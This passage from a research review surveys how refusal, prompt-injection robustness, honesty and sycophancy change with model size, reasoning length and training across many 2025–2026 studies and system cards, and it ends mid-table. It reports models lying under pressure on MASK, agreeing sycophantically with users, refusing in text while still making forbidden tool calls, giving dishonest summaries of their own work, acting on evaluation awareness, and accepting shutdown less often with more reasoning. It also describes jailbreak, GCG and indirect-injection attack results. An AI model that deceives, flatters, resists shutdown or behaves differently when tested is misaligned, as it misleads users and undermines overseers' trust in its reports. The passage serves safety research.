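A model that works through tools, often over many steps, is called an agent. In a chat, a model can refuse by saying no, but an agent must also not take the action. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat also refuse to carry them out with tools. They gave eight open models the same harmful requests from AgentHarm, both as ordinary chat and as tasks with the relevant tools and an instruction to use them. Six of the models form three pairs, each from a single family.

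| Smaller → larger model | Refused in chat | Refused with tools | Fall, points | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B → 70B | 94.1% → 89.2% | 9.6% → 60.7% | 84 → 28 | 5.01 → 1.68 |
| Qwen3 8B → 32B | 97.1% → 96.8% | 53.7% → 29.5% | 43 → 67 | 3.36 → 4.28 |
| Gemma-4 12B → 31B | 93.5% → 94.5% | 78.0% → 67.3% | 16 → 27 | 1.40 → 2.12 |

The gap in refusal rates between chat and tool use shrank with model size in Llama but grew in Qwen and Gemma, whether measured in percentage points or log-odds. Chat refusal rates were almost the same within each pair of models, so chat tests alone would not have revealed these differences.

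A judge model scored the chat replies, while in the tool condition a model complied if it called the relevant function. If a botched call counts as a refusal, small models could look safer than they are, which might explain part of the trend in Qwen and Gemma, but Llama-3.1-8B, at least, could evidently make the calls.

Models seem to have more trouble refusing harmful tool requests than recognizing them. Rodríguez and colleagues took the direction in each model's activations that separates harmful from harmless chat requests and applied it to the tool requests. Given one harmful and one harmless request, it ranked them correctly 76% to 91% of the time. But at the same apparent level of harm, models refused less often when they had tools, especially for requests that seemed only mildly harmful. Even when the instructions told the models to reply in prose, showing them the tools produced between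 23% and 62% of the full drop in refusal. This gap between recognizing harm and refusing also appeared in the tests in African languages, and it was no smaller in the larger Qwen and Gemma models.

Refusals were also easier to break when tools were present. On requests that a model had refused both in chat and with tools, a short run of the token-search attack GCG overcame 83% of the tool refusals by Llama-3.1-8B and 100% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, but none of either model's chat refusals. The attack overcame far fewer of the Gemma-4 models' tool refusals (20% and 25%). These percentages seem to rest on only about a dozen requests per model, so the differences between sizes are weak evidence about the effect of scale.

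Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured what share of the requests that a model refused in chat led to a forbidden tool call. The rate showed no pattern by model size. It was 10% for Command R 7B, 13% for Gemma 3 27B, 23% for Llama-3.1-70B, 29% for Mistral-7B and 52% for Qwen3-14B. Command R's rate was low partly because it rarely used tools at all. It made a call in response to only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

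Size may matter more when the developer's instructions reinforce the safety training. Adding a safety reminder cut the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B and from 37% to 11% for Llama-3.1-70B, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral-7B. Measured in log-odds, the reminder helped the two largest models most. We would expect this if larger models follow instructions better, but five models from five families are weak evidence. Reminders do not eliminate failures in commercial models either. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports 219 cases across six frontier models in which the model refused in text but still attempted a forbidden tool call, despite instructions that stressed safety.

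Material that an agent retrieves can also weaken refusal. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) examined 50 requests per model on which a web page had already weakened refusal. After a relevant page, the average probability of refusing fell from 83% to 18% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 92% to 30% in Qwen2.5-14B. After an unrelated page, it fell only to 77% in the 7B model and 79% in the 14B model.

Which model's refusals weakened more depends on how the shift in log-odds is calculated. The study reports shifts of 7.85 for the smaller model and 6.81 for the larger, which suggests that the larger model's refusals transfer better. Calculating log-odds from the average probabilities instead gives shifts of 3.1 and 3.3, which reverses the order. The study's figures give heavy weight to requests whose refusal probability starts very near 100%. With only two model sizes and a sample selected for failures,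 both calculations provide little evidence about the effect of scale.

### Instructions planted in documents and web pages

Agents may also face indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or file. The user's request is usually harmless, so there is no ASR on ordinary inputs to subtract, and the studies below measure only the level of failure.

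*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the largest early test, a public competition in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break the rules of 44 simulated jobs. Direct messages succeeded 5.7% of the time and planted instructions 27.1%. More capable models were somewhat less vulnerable on average, but there were so many exceptions that Zou and colleagues saw little consistent relationship between vulnerability and capability or size. GPT-4.5, which they describe as about ten times larger than GPT-4o, was not proportionally more robust.

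*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later competition that concentrated on planted instructions. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Capability again correlated only weakly with robustness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was very capable despite being the most vulnerable. The overall success rate of about 3% was much lower than in 2025, but the scenarios were different, so the drop may not reflect progress. Success rates also depend on which models participants choose to attack and how skilled they have become by then.

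*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids that last problem by using a fixed set of attacks. It placed 56 kinds of planted instruction in 40 computing tasks and ran 19 models on them. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 19.6%. The table gives the closest comparisons by size. It also compares GPT-5-Nano with GPT-5 by product tier, since OpenAI has not published their sizes.

| Smaller → larger model | ASR, model judge | ASR, automatic checks | User's task completed under attack |
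|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B → Llama-3.1 8B | 29.9% → 22.0% | 16.2% → 13.9% | 13.8% → 36.1% |
| Gemma-3 12B → 27B | 18.7% → 13.8% | 11.8% → 9.8% | 47.1% → 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B → 32B | 20.9% → 25.7% | 14.6% → 18.4% | 62.9% → 63.1% |
| GPT-5-Nano → GPT-5 | 8.4% → 26.3% | 5.6% → 25.8% | 63.3% → 94.3% |

The larger model was safer in two pairs and less safe in two. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as part of the job and carried them out along with the user's task, so its competence may have made it more vulnerable. Being less capable offered little protection, however, since Llama-3.2-3B completed few tasks and still had one of the highest attack success rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 3.2%, but only because a spending limit cut its runs short.

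The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had succeeded in other software and replayed them in two commercial coding tools, where 22% succeeded again. Chance probably explains some of the fall, since an attack that worked once would not work every time even in the original software. On a harder set of tasks, warning five models about planted instructions reduced the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. With the warning, the rate for Qwen3-4B, one of the smallest models in the study, was 1.4%, so small models can also benefit from a clear warning.

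### Longer reasoning before the answer

The same model can write a few dozen tokens of reasoning before it answers, or many thousands, without any change in its size.

Zaremba and colleagues varied reasoning time in o1-preview and o1-mini without training either model against the attacks. When the rules were clear, attacks usually succeeded less often as reasoning increased. In most settings, the success rate fell to zero both for instructions planted in websites and for attempts to force wrong answers to arithmetic problems. Forty human testers who attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. Attacks found at other levels worked 36% of the time when tried at the lowest level and 19% when tried at the highest.

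As reasoning increased, some attacks at first succeeded more often, apparently because a model with very little reasoning could not do what the attacker wanted. This resembles the pattern suggested earlier for model size and unfamiliar formats.

More reasoning did not help when an attacker could keep rewording a harmful request. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since a reworded request may no longer clearly break the rules. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and also found that more reasoning helped against some attacks but not others. When the prompt told QwQ-32B to ignore planted instructions, it ignored about 35% of them with a reasoning limit of 100 tokens and about 75% with a limit of 16,000. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of plain harmful requests at every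 limit.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) offers a possible reason for the flat result. A model's activations at the first token of its reasoning already largely predicted whether it would refuse, and later passages that looked like deliberation had limited influence. Grok failed much less often with reasoning than without it, as described at the start, but this does not necessarily conflict with the finding, because switching reasoning on can change more about a model than extending reasoning it already does.

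Reasoning seems to help more when a model has to work out that a request is harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the parts of a harmful aim through long inputs and found that more reasoning effort made gpt-oss-120b safer at every length, with diminishing gains. The benefit also depends on earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped most in models that were already robust, and that model size did not explain the difference.

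A model's reasoning can itself contain harmful material. When Wu, Xiang and colleagues scored the reasoning text instead of the final answer, the rate at which R1-Qwen-14B resisted planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. This matters most if users can read the reasoning, or if the model can use tools while it reasons.

Longer reasoning has also changed what some models say about themselves. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions about being switched off. With more reasoning, the share of answers accepting being switched off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose slightly from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3, and stayed at about 71% for DeepSeek R1. Gema and colleagues chose to focus on this test because its trends were clear, while most of their other safety tests gave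 flat or noisy results. The questions were also hypothetical, and Claude often questioned whether its apparent preference was real.

In the same study, Gema and colleagues reran tasks on which larger models had done worse in an earlier contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize. Performance on these tasks declined little when models reasoned for longer, which is a direct reason to consider reasoning time and model size separately.

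## Honesty across model sizes and settings

Developers also train models to be honest, which is harder to test than refusal. A model that gives a wrong answer may not know the right one, or it may know it and say something else because its instructions call for it or the user seems to want it. Researchers therefore separate accuracy (whether a model's beliefs are true) from honesty (whether it says what it believes). "Belief" here only means the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards another. A model that sincerely repeats a myth is inaccurate but honest. Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth.

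TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark by Lin, Hilton and Evans, tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. It provided the best-known early sign that scale could make models less truthful, because larger models at first repeated misconceptions more often. One explanation is that a model trained to predict human text learns popular errors, and a larger model learns them better. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *The MASK Benchmark* that the trend later reversed, with scores rising with size among still larger models. Many of the later models had also had preference training, so size may not be the whole reason. Neither trend is good evidence about honesty, because TruthfulQA does not check what a model believes.

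### How MASK tests for lying

Ren and colleagues built MASK to separate the two. For each of its 1,500 examples, a person wrote a pressure prompt, a realistic task in which a false statement would be useful. For example, the model being tested might have to write a press statement for an organization that would look better if the US poverty rate were lower. A language model derived a checkable proposition from each prompt, such as whether the rate in 2020 was above 5%.

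The test sends the pressure prompt in one conversation and records what the model states. In separate conversations, without any pressure, it asks the model about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions it adds two related questions. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief. A judge model then reduces each reply to a value of the proposition (for example, "above 5%", "not above 5%" or no clear answer), and a program compares the values. With $S$ for the statement under pressure, $B$ for the belief and $T$ for the truth, the model lies if $S \neq B$ and is inaccurate if $B \neq T$. The honesty score is

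$$\text{honesty} = 1 - P(\text{lie}),$$

so evasive answers and missing beliefs count in the model's favour. About a quarter of the examples skip the belief questions, because the prompt itself gives the model the facts.

The method worked reasonably well in two checks. Its automatic results matched the researchers' hand labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, outside the pressured role, whether it had just lied, and its answers matched the method's results in 83.6% of the clear cases.

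Across 27 models from five developers, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. (A value of 1 means identical rankings, and −1 means opposite ones.) Part of the negative correlation comes from small models that have no stable beliefs and so cannot lie. The correlation weakened when Ren and colleagues left out those cases, and disappeared when they also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once. Their data give good evidence that scale did not improve honesty, and weaker evidence that it reduced honesty.

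Comparisons within model families help separate the effects. In the table, "neither" covers evasive answers and missing beliefs. The last column gives lies as a share of the cases that were clearly honest or clearly lies.

| Model | Accuracy | Honest | Lie | Neither | Lies, clear cases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.8% | 15.9% | 15.4% | 68.7% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.8% | 30.7% | 33.8% | 35.5% | 52% |
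| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.6% | 28.9% | 39.0% | 32.1% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.4% | 26.5% | 47.7% | 25.8% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.7% | 28.7% | 43.9% | 27.4% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.0% | 23.2% | 49.2% | 27.6% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 18.8% | 23.5% | 57.7% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73.8% | 27.1% | 43.5% | 29.4% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 72.1% | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 56% |

In Qwen2.5, the share of lies more than tripled with size, mostly because the larger models gave many more answers that could be classed as either honest or a lie. Lies also made up a larger share of these answers, rising from 57% at 7 billion parameters to 68% at 72 billion. The smallest model is a poor baseline for this comparison because random answers to yes-or-no questions would give a figure of about 50%. The largest Llama model lied much less often than the 70-billion-parameter one, mainly because more of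 its answers were classed as "neither", and it was also explicitly honest less often.

Unlike refusal tests, MASK cannot separate the level of failure from the shift gap. It treats a model's answer without pressure as the model's belief, so the rate of lying without pressure is zero by definition. The rate of lying under pressure is therefore both the level of failure and the shift gap.

### Lying or playing a role

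A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter objected that MASK may not measure dishonesty. The reader argued that more capable models are more accurate by default and also better at taking on any role a prompt implies. A model that writes a misleading press statement may be following instructions, as an actor does, without intending to deceive.

Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by leaving out obvious fiction and silly requests, but some prompts still ask for the false claim outright. According to the description accompanying Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, these direct prompts make up 15% to 25% of most categories and about half of the disinformation category. Conversely, telling the model to be honest raised Llama-2-7B's score by 12.2 points and Llama-2-13B's by 8.8.

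If larger models lie more on MASK because they play roles better, the cause is the same skill at following instructions that made some larger models more vulnerable to jailbreak templates. A lower honesty score then need not mean that larger models are less inclined to be honest in ordinary conversation. The lies could still do harm, because they would mislead people who read the press statement.

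Another result suggests that honesty involves disposition as well as skill. Ren and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and used the choices to estimate how much each model valued honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet, over dishonest ones. Models that valued honesty more lied less often on MASK.

### Honesty scores since 2025

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most honest model in the original test, was explicitly honest in about 46% of cases (47.6% in the detailed results). Most of the newer, much higher scores also count evasive answers and missing beliefs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4% when these were included. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of one of Anthropic's reports, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. By this measure, the rate of lying fell substantially, from about 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet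 to about 5% for Claude Mythos Preview.

Progress has been uneven across developers and model tiers. The top score on the leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, is 96.3%, while several well-known models from 2025 scored between 40% and 60%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3% with reasoning, and Claude Opus 4, which is from the same generation and presumably larger, scored 87.9%. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* describes a rerun with seven newer models. Most followed the original trend, in which more compute did not make models more honest, but two were much more honest than their estimated compute would predict.

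*DeepSight* (2026) reports the opposite trend. On MASK and two other honesty tests, open models with up to 30 billion parameters did worse than larger ones, and the light "Flash" versions of commercial models did worse than the full versions. The biggest gap on MASK was 19 points. The smaller and larger groups also differ in developer and generation, so this does not overturn the original result. The opposite trend could mean that developers now put more honesty training into their flagship models, or that small models now have enough stable beliefs to lie about. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes another MASK-style test, in which about 83% of models gave in to pressure and models of similar size and accuracy differed widely in honesty.

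Honesty scores can also fall in later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest on MASK than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It was more likely to write false claims, such as that the moon landing was fake, when the developer's instructions called for them. Its reasoning identified the claims as false but treated them as low in harm. In the same assessment, Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier models and made fewer false claims to have finished a task. Honesty towards the user and honesty under a developer's instructions evidently do not always improve together.

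### Sycophancy and model size

Early research found that sycophancy grew with scale. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues in which larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer. In many recent tests, larger models are less sycophantic, at least when the user is wrong about a matter of fact.

In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), larger models were less likely to give up a correct answer after a user stated a wrong opinion. They were no better at correcting their own wrong answers without help. They also tended to be more confident when they gave in, so their remaining failures may be harder for users to spot. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) tested small open models that score pictures and found that larger models were less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the logarithm of size.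 The reported significance level implies that it tested only about six models, too few to separate the effect of size from differences between model families.

The trend is less regular within families. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that mid-sized Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 models were sometimes much easier to sway than smaller or larger ones when a user claimed authority. In *SyPS* (2026), the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, was the least sensitive to social cues, but sensitivity varied widely among models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

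Small models can also seem independent because they are unable to do what the user wants. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) gave models hard arithmetic problems with wrong hints. The stronger models followed the hints more often, and GPT-3.5 never did. But GPT-3.5 followed wrong hints 24% to 32% of the time on easier problems, so it probably never followed them on the hard problems because it could not work them into an answer. Similarly, a model looked safe on encoded harmful requests because it could not read them. In the eight sycophantic failures that the study examined from the stronger model, the model worked out the correct answer, noted that the hint was wrong and then gave the hint as its answer. It had not changed its belief, so these cases are closer to the lies in MASK than to honest mistakes.

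### The audit of Gemini models

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) shows most clearly that the size trend can change direction. Keough, an independent researcher, sent eight Gemini models from three generations 350 prompts, including false premises, claims of authority and demands for praise. Each model received the prompts with no special instructions, with a short instruction to put truth before agreement, and with a longer set of reasoning steps. A judge model scored sycophancy from 1 (none) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement with a false or harmful premise).

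| | Pro | Flash | Pro minus Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2.5, all prompts | 1.94 | 1.71 | +0.23 |
| Generation 3.0, all prompts | 1.46 | 1.53 | −0.06 |
| Generation 2.5, demands for praise | 4.15 | 3.66 | +0.49 |
| Generation 3.0, demands for praise | 3.19 and 3.29 | 2.64 | +0.55 and +0.65 |

The first two rows average over all three kinds of instruction, and the last two cover only prompts without special instructions. Google has not published the models' sizes, but Pro is the more capable tier and presumably the larger one. The second row combines the two Pro versions of generation 3.0.

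The order reversed overall, but both Pro models were still clearly more sycophantic than Flash in response to demands for praise. The overall difference in generation 3.0 is also tiny, and Keough calculates that the published margins of error are about 2.3 times too narrow because the same prompts recur across models. It is safer to say that the overall gap between Pro and Flash disappeared than that Pro became better than Flash.

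The scores themselves call for caution. The judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the models tested and had the lowest sycophancy score. A DeepSeek judge gave scores about half a point lower for all three generations, so there is no sign that the Gemini judge favoured its own models. The human check is weaker, because its five raters included Keough and three family members, and their scores correlated with the judge's at only 0.23.

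### How training could reverse the trend

Keough does not claim to know why the order changed, but the mathematics of preference training shows how it could. Take the training objective described earlier, with a reward $R$ and a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, and ignore the term for predicting ordinary text. For two possible answers, one that agrees with a mistaken user and one that corrects the mistake, the best possible model $\pi$ satisfies

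$$\ln\frac{\pi(\text{agree})}{\pi(\text{correct})} = \ln\frac{\pi_0(\text{agree})}{\pi_0(\text{correct})} + \frac{R(\text{agree}) - R(\text{correct})}{\beta}.$$

The first term on the right is the model's tendency from earlier training. The second is the effect of preference training, and its sign depends on which answer gets the higher reward.

Researchers disagree about whether sycophancy comes mainly from preference training or from earlier stages. *PARROT* (2025) describes a study by Sharma and colleagues of about 15,000 human comparisons, in which agreeing with the user's beliefs made an answer about 6% more likely to be preferred. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in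 three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo and Tülu, and concluded that it arises mainly in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two positions are compatible if preference data usually adds a little to an existing tendency.

Size could matter because larger models learn the reward more completely. Suppose that a small and a large model both start by agreeing with mistaken users 30% of the time, and that fully learning the reward would shift the log-odds of agreement by one unit. The small model makes half of that shift and the large one nine-tenths. If the reward favours agreement, the small model ends at 41% and the large one at 51%. If the developer changes the data so that the reward favours correction equally strongly, they end at 21% and 15%. The large model is therefore more sycophantic than the small one only when the reward favours agreement.

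Keough suggests, without evidence, that Google may have switched to DPO, the form of preference training used with RefusEU. In theory, DPO aims at the same optimum as the method it would have replaced when the preferences are the same, so a change in the preference data is at least as plausible. Sycophancy also responds strongly to instructions and to training, as Irpan and colleagues showed with consistency training. In the Gemini audit, the short instruction cut average sycophancy from 2.21 to 1.16, a drop several times the difference between Pro and Flash in either generation.

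### Honesty in other languages and in agent tasks

Researchers have compared refusal in models of many sizes across dozens of languages, but no similar comparison seems to exist for honesty. It would be hard to do well because, as experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest, a model's beliefs may differ between languages. A model that states something false in Yoruba is not lying if it would also give that answer to a neutral question in Yoruba. A fair test would have to ask for the model's beliefs in the same language as the pressure prompt and exclude cases where it has no stable belief. Otherwise, small models would look especially honest in the languages they know least.

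Evidence from agent tasks mostly compares model generations. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's summary of Anthropic's test results, reports that Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, versus 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two models differ in tier, generation and training, so the improvement cannot be attributed to size. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but less aligned overall than recent models in the more capable Opus and Mythos classes.

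Models may do well in such tests partly because they recognize that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's analysis of its models' internal activity during behavioural audits. In 43% of transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how much this changes behaviour, or in which direction. If more capable models recognize tests more often and behave better in them, honesty scores will increasingly overstate honesty in ordinary use.

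Reasoning before answering seems to help some models. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that it made honest answers more likely, and on the MASK leaderboard Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.1% with reasoning and 72.3% without. More reasoning did not help OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 49.7%, 48.9% and 46.8% at low, medium and high effort.

A model's written reasoning may be misleading, for instance if it leaves out a hint that determined the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured how faithfully 12 models reported their reasons and found that the number of parameters used for each token explained only 7% of the variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0%. The smaller OLMo-3-7B-Think scored 56.9%, so size may have helped within the OLMo family, although the larger model is also a newer release.

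### Less training or less benefit from scale

The Qwen2.5 family allows an unusually direct comparison between honesty and refusal. Howe et al. and Pal both found that its larger models refuse harmful requests more reliably, but on MASK the larger models lied more. Scale, or the training that came with it, improved refusal but not honesty in this family.

A lack of honesty training is a likely reason. Refusal data is a standard part of safety training, but most developers have only recently begun to report how their models behave under pressure to lie. Scores for Claude models rose by more than 20 points in about a year, and models of similar size from different developers still differ greatly. Both would be unlikely if size largely determined honesty.

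Training experiments also show that both honesty and dishonesty can spread beyond the training examples. Canale's correction for false answers carried over to new questions in the same format, but in GENIES, scale did not help, on average, with tests designed to expose a wrongly learned rule. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on misaligned examples can make models more broadly dishonest, including on tasks from MASK. These results do not settle whether larger models are better at staying honest in unfamiliar situations.

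Honesty may also be harder to teach because the right behaviour is less clear. A model should refuse to help with a violent crime in any language or format. But developers have good reasons to ask for fiction, debate practice or a character who holds false beliefs, and a model has to work out when playing a role becomes misleading someone. Mythos 5.1 recognized that the claims it was asked to write were false but, by Anthropic's standard, misjudged whether they mattered. Larger models will probably be better at telling these situations apart, but they will also play the roles more convincingly.

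Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving models of several sizes from one family the same honesty training, then testing them under roles and pressures that the training did not include. If the larger models were more honest, the flat or falling trend on MASK would mostly result from what developers chose to train.

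## Frontier systems from one generation to the next

Developers usually publish a system card, a long report on their own tests, with each leading model. The cards cover the strongest models in use, which few academic experiments include. But the cards are weak evidence about scale, because developers keep most of these models' sizes secret and often introduce new filters as well as new training with a new generation.

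### Models and the filters around them

Commercial systems often combine a model with classifiers, which are separate programs that scan the conversation and can block a reply. When a classifier blocks a harmful answer, the system has worked even though the model failed to refuse. Only the model's own tendency to refuse is evidence of whether safety training generalizes.

Anthropic released one model in two forms that differ only in their safeguards. Claude Fable 5, the public version, passes queries on some sensitive topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, available to a small group of security specialists, lacks some of these safeguards. The safeguards affect fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they can determine most of the results on a specialized test. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI saw Fable 5 refuse nearly 100%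 of biology and cybersecurity questions. Treating that figure as the model's own refusal rate would greatly overstate what the model had learned.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a universal jailbreak (an attack that works on many different harmful requests) found by an automated search. OpenAI measured how many cybersecurity tasks an attacker could complete with it, with and without the filters. With the filters off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of its generation, completed 83.0% of the tasks, about the same as without the jailbreak (83.6%). With the filters on, the rate was 10.0%, and further fixes reduced it to 0%, so nearly all the protection on these tasks came from the filters.

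OpenAI runs most of its refusal tests with the filters off, so its system cards show the models' own behaviour better than tests of the finished products do.

### A matched pair of models

Safety training also changes in style between generations. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material, but refused a more suspicious-sounding version that asked for the same information. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, blame training that teaches a model to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. Their alternative, safe-completion training, scores the answer instead. The reward is

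$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $h$ is the answer's helpfulness and $s$ its safety, both between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe answer earns nothing, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little. The model therefore learns to give whatever general information is safe, or to explain its refusal and suggest an alternative.

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had the same design, pretraining data and amount of safety training, and differed only in the style of that training. The production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, differed in safety training style and in much else, including data and overall ability. Human reviewers rated answers to 2,000 real user requests, some of them harmless, on topics related to illegal behaviour.

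| | Controlled pair | o3 → GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% → 90% | 85% → 90% |
| Average safety rating (0 to 3) | 2.51 → 2.57 | 2.46 → 2.59 |
| Reduction in clearly unsafe answers | 33% | 50% |
| Judged the more helpful of the two | 30% → 53% | 32% → 56% |

Changing only the style of training raised the share of safe answers by three percentage points (0.30 in log-odds), while the whole step from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking raised it by five (0.46). By the average rating, training style accounts for a little under half of the improvement. Someone who compared only o3 and GPT-5 Thinking could easily have credited all of it to a larger or more capable model.

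Automatic grading of about 9,000 ChatGPT requests gave a different result. On openly malicious requests, GPT-5 Thinking was 10 points safer than o3, while the two models in the controlled comparison were about equally safe. The same happened with 620 requests related to biological risks. Style seems to have helped mainly when the user's intent was unclear, and something else made GPT-5 Thinking safer on the rest. The cause could be scale, better safety data or stronger reasoning.

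Even this subtraction is rough. The models in the controlled experiment resembled o4-mini, a lighter model than o3, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models learn safe completion especially well. If so, the effect of training style depends on the model's ability, and the improvement can't be divided into a fixed share for each. Training models of two sizes in each style would test this.

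The ASR also does not measure the change in how harmful the failures are. Among unsafe answers on biology, 42.7% of o3's posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

### Uneven progress and tests near their ceilings

Newer models are not steadily safer. The GPT-5.6 card compares models from GPT-5.1 onwards on ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI chose because its existing models had handled them badly, so the rates of unsafe answers are far higher than in ordinary use. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate fell from 19.2% to 1.8% for hateful content but rose from 4.5% to 6.6% for violent illegal behaviour. It also rose from 0% to 3.8% for extremism, although the published rates fit a test of only 53 conversations, in which case 3.8% would be two answers.

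OpenAI built this harder set because models scored too close to 100% on its predecessor. Jailbreak tests had the same problem, so for GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed every example that all its models, including the old GPT-4o, had handled safely. On the remaining examples, GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant, partly because of grading errors.

Scores for harmful requests that combine text and images are also near 100%, with every model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 scoring at least 96.6% safe. The text conversations were chosen for their difficulty and do not match the image requests, so comparing the two sets of scores does not give a shift gap or show that images weaken refusal less than other changes of input do. The GPT-5.6 card has no section on safety by language either, but Zhang and colleagues' multilingual tests provide some of the missing evidence.

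OpenAI's system cards show the trade-off with over-refusal most clearly in biology. The table combines figures from the GPT-5.6 card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Dual-use requests are requests for information that has both legitimate and harmful uses.

| Model | Unsafe, severe requests | Unsafe, dual-use requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 7.9% | 15.2% |
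| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 4.5% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.4% | 7.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.0% | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but refused twice as many harmless requests. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 refused far fewer but were somewhat less safe, and only Astra did well on all three measures. The three GPT-5.6 models, from the cheapest (Luna) to the most capable (Sol), performed almost identically.

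Astra's 0.2% is close to the limit of what this test can detect. A test by SecureBio was much harder. Even with OpenAI's safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refused more harmless requests (4.7%, compared with 1%). SecureBio's view of what a model should refuse may differ from OpenAI's, and some of the answers it counted as failures may carry little risk.

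### Jailbreaks across generations and tiers

GPT-6 also comes in tiers. Sol is cheaper than Astra, and Luna is the cheapest and fastest. The more capable tiers are presumably larger. The table gives the attack success rate on a fixed set of jailbreaks with the filters off.

| Topic | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
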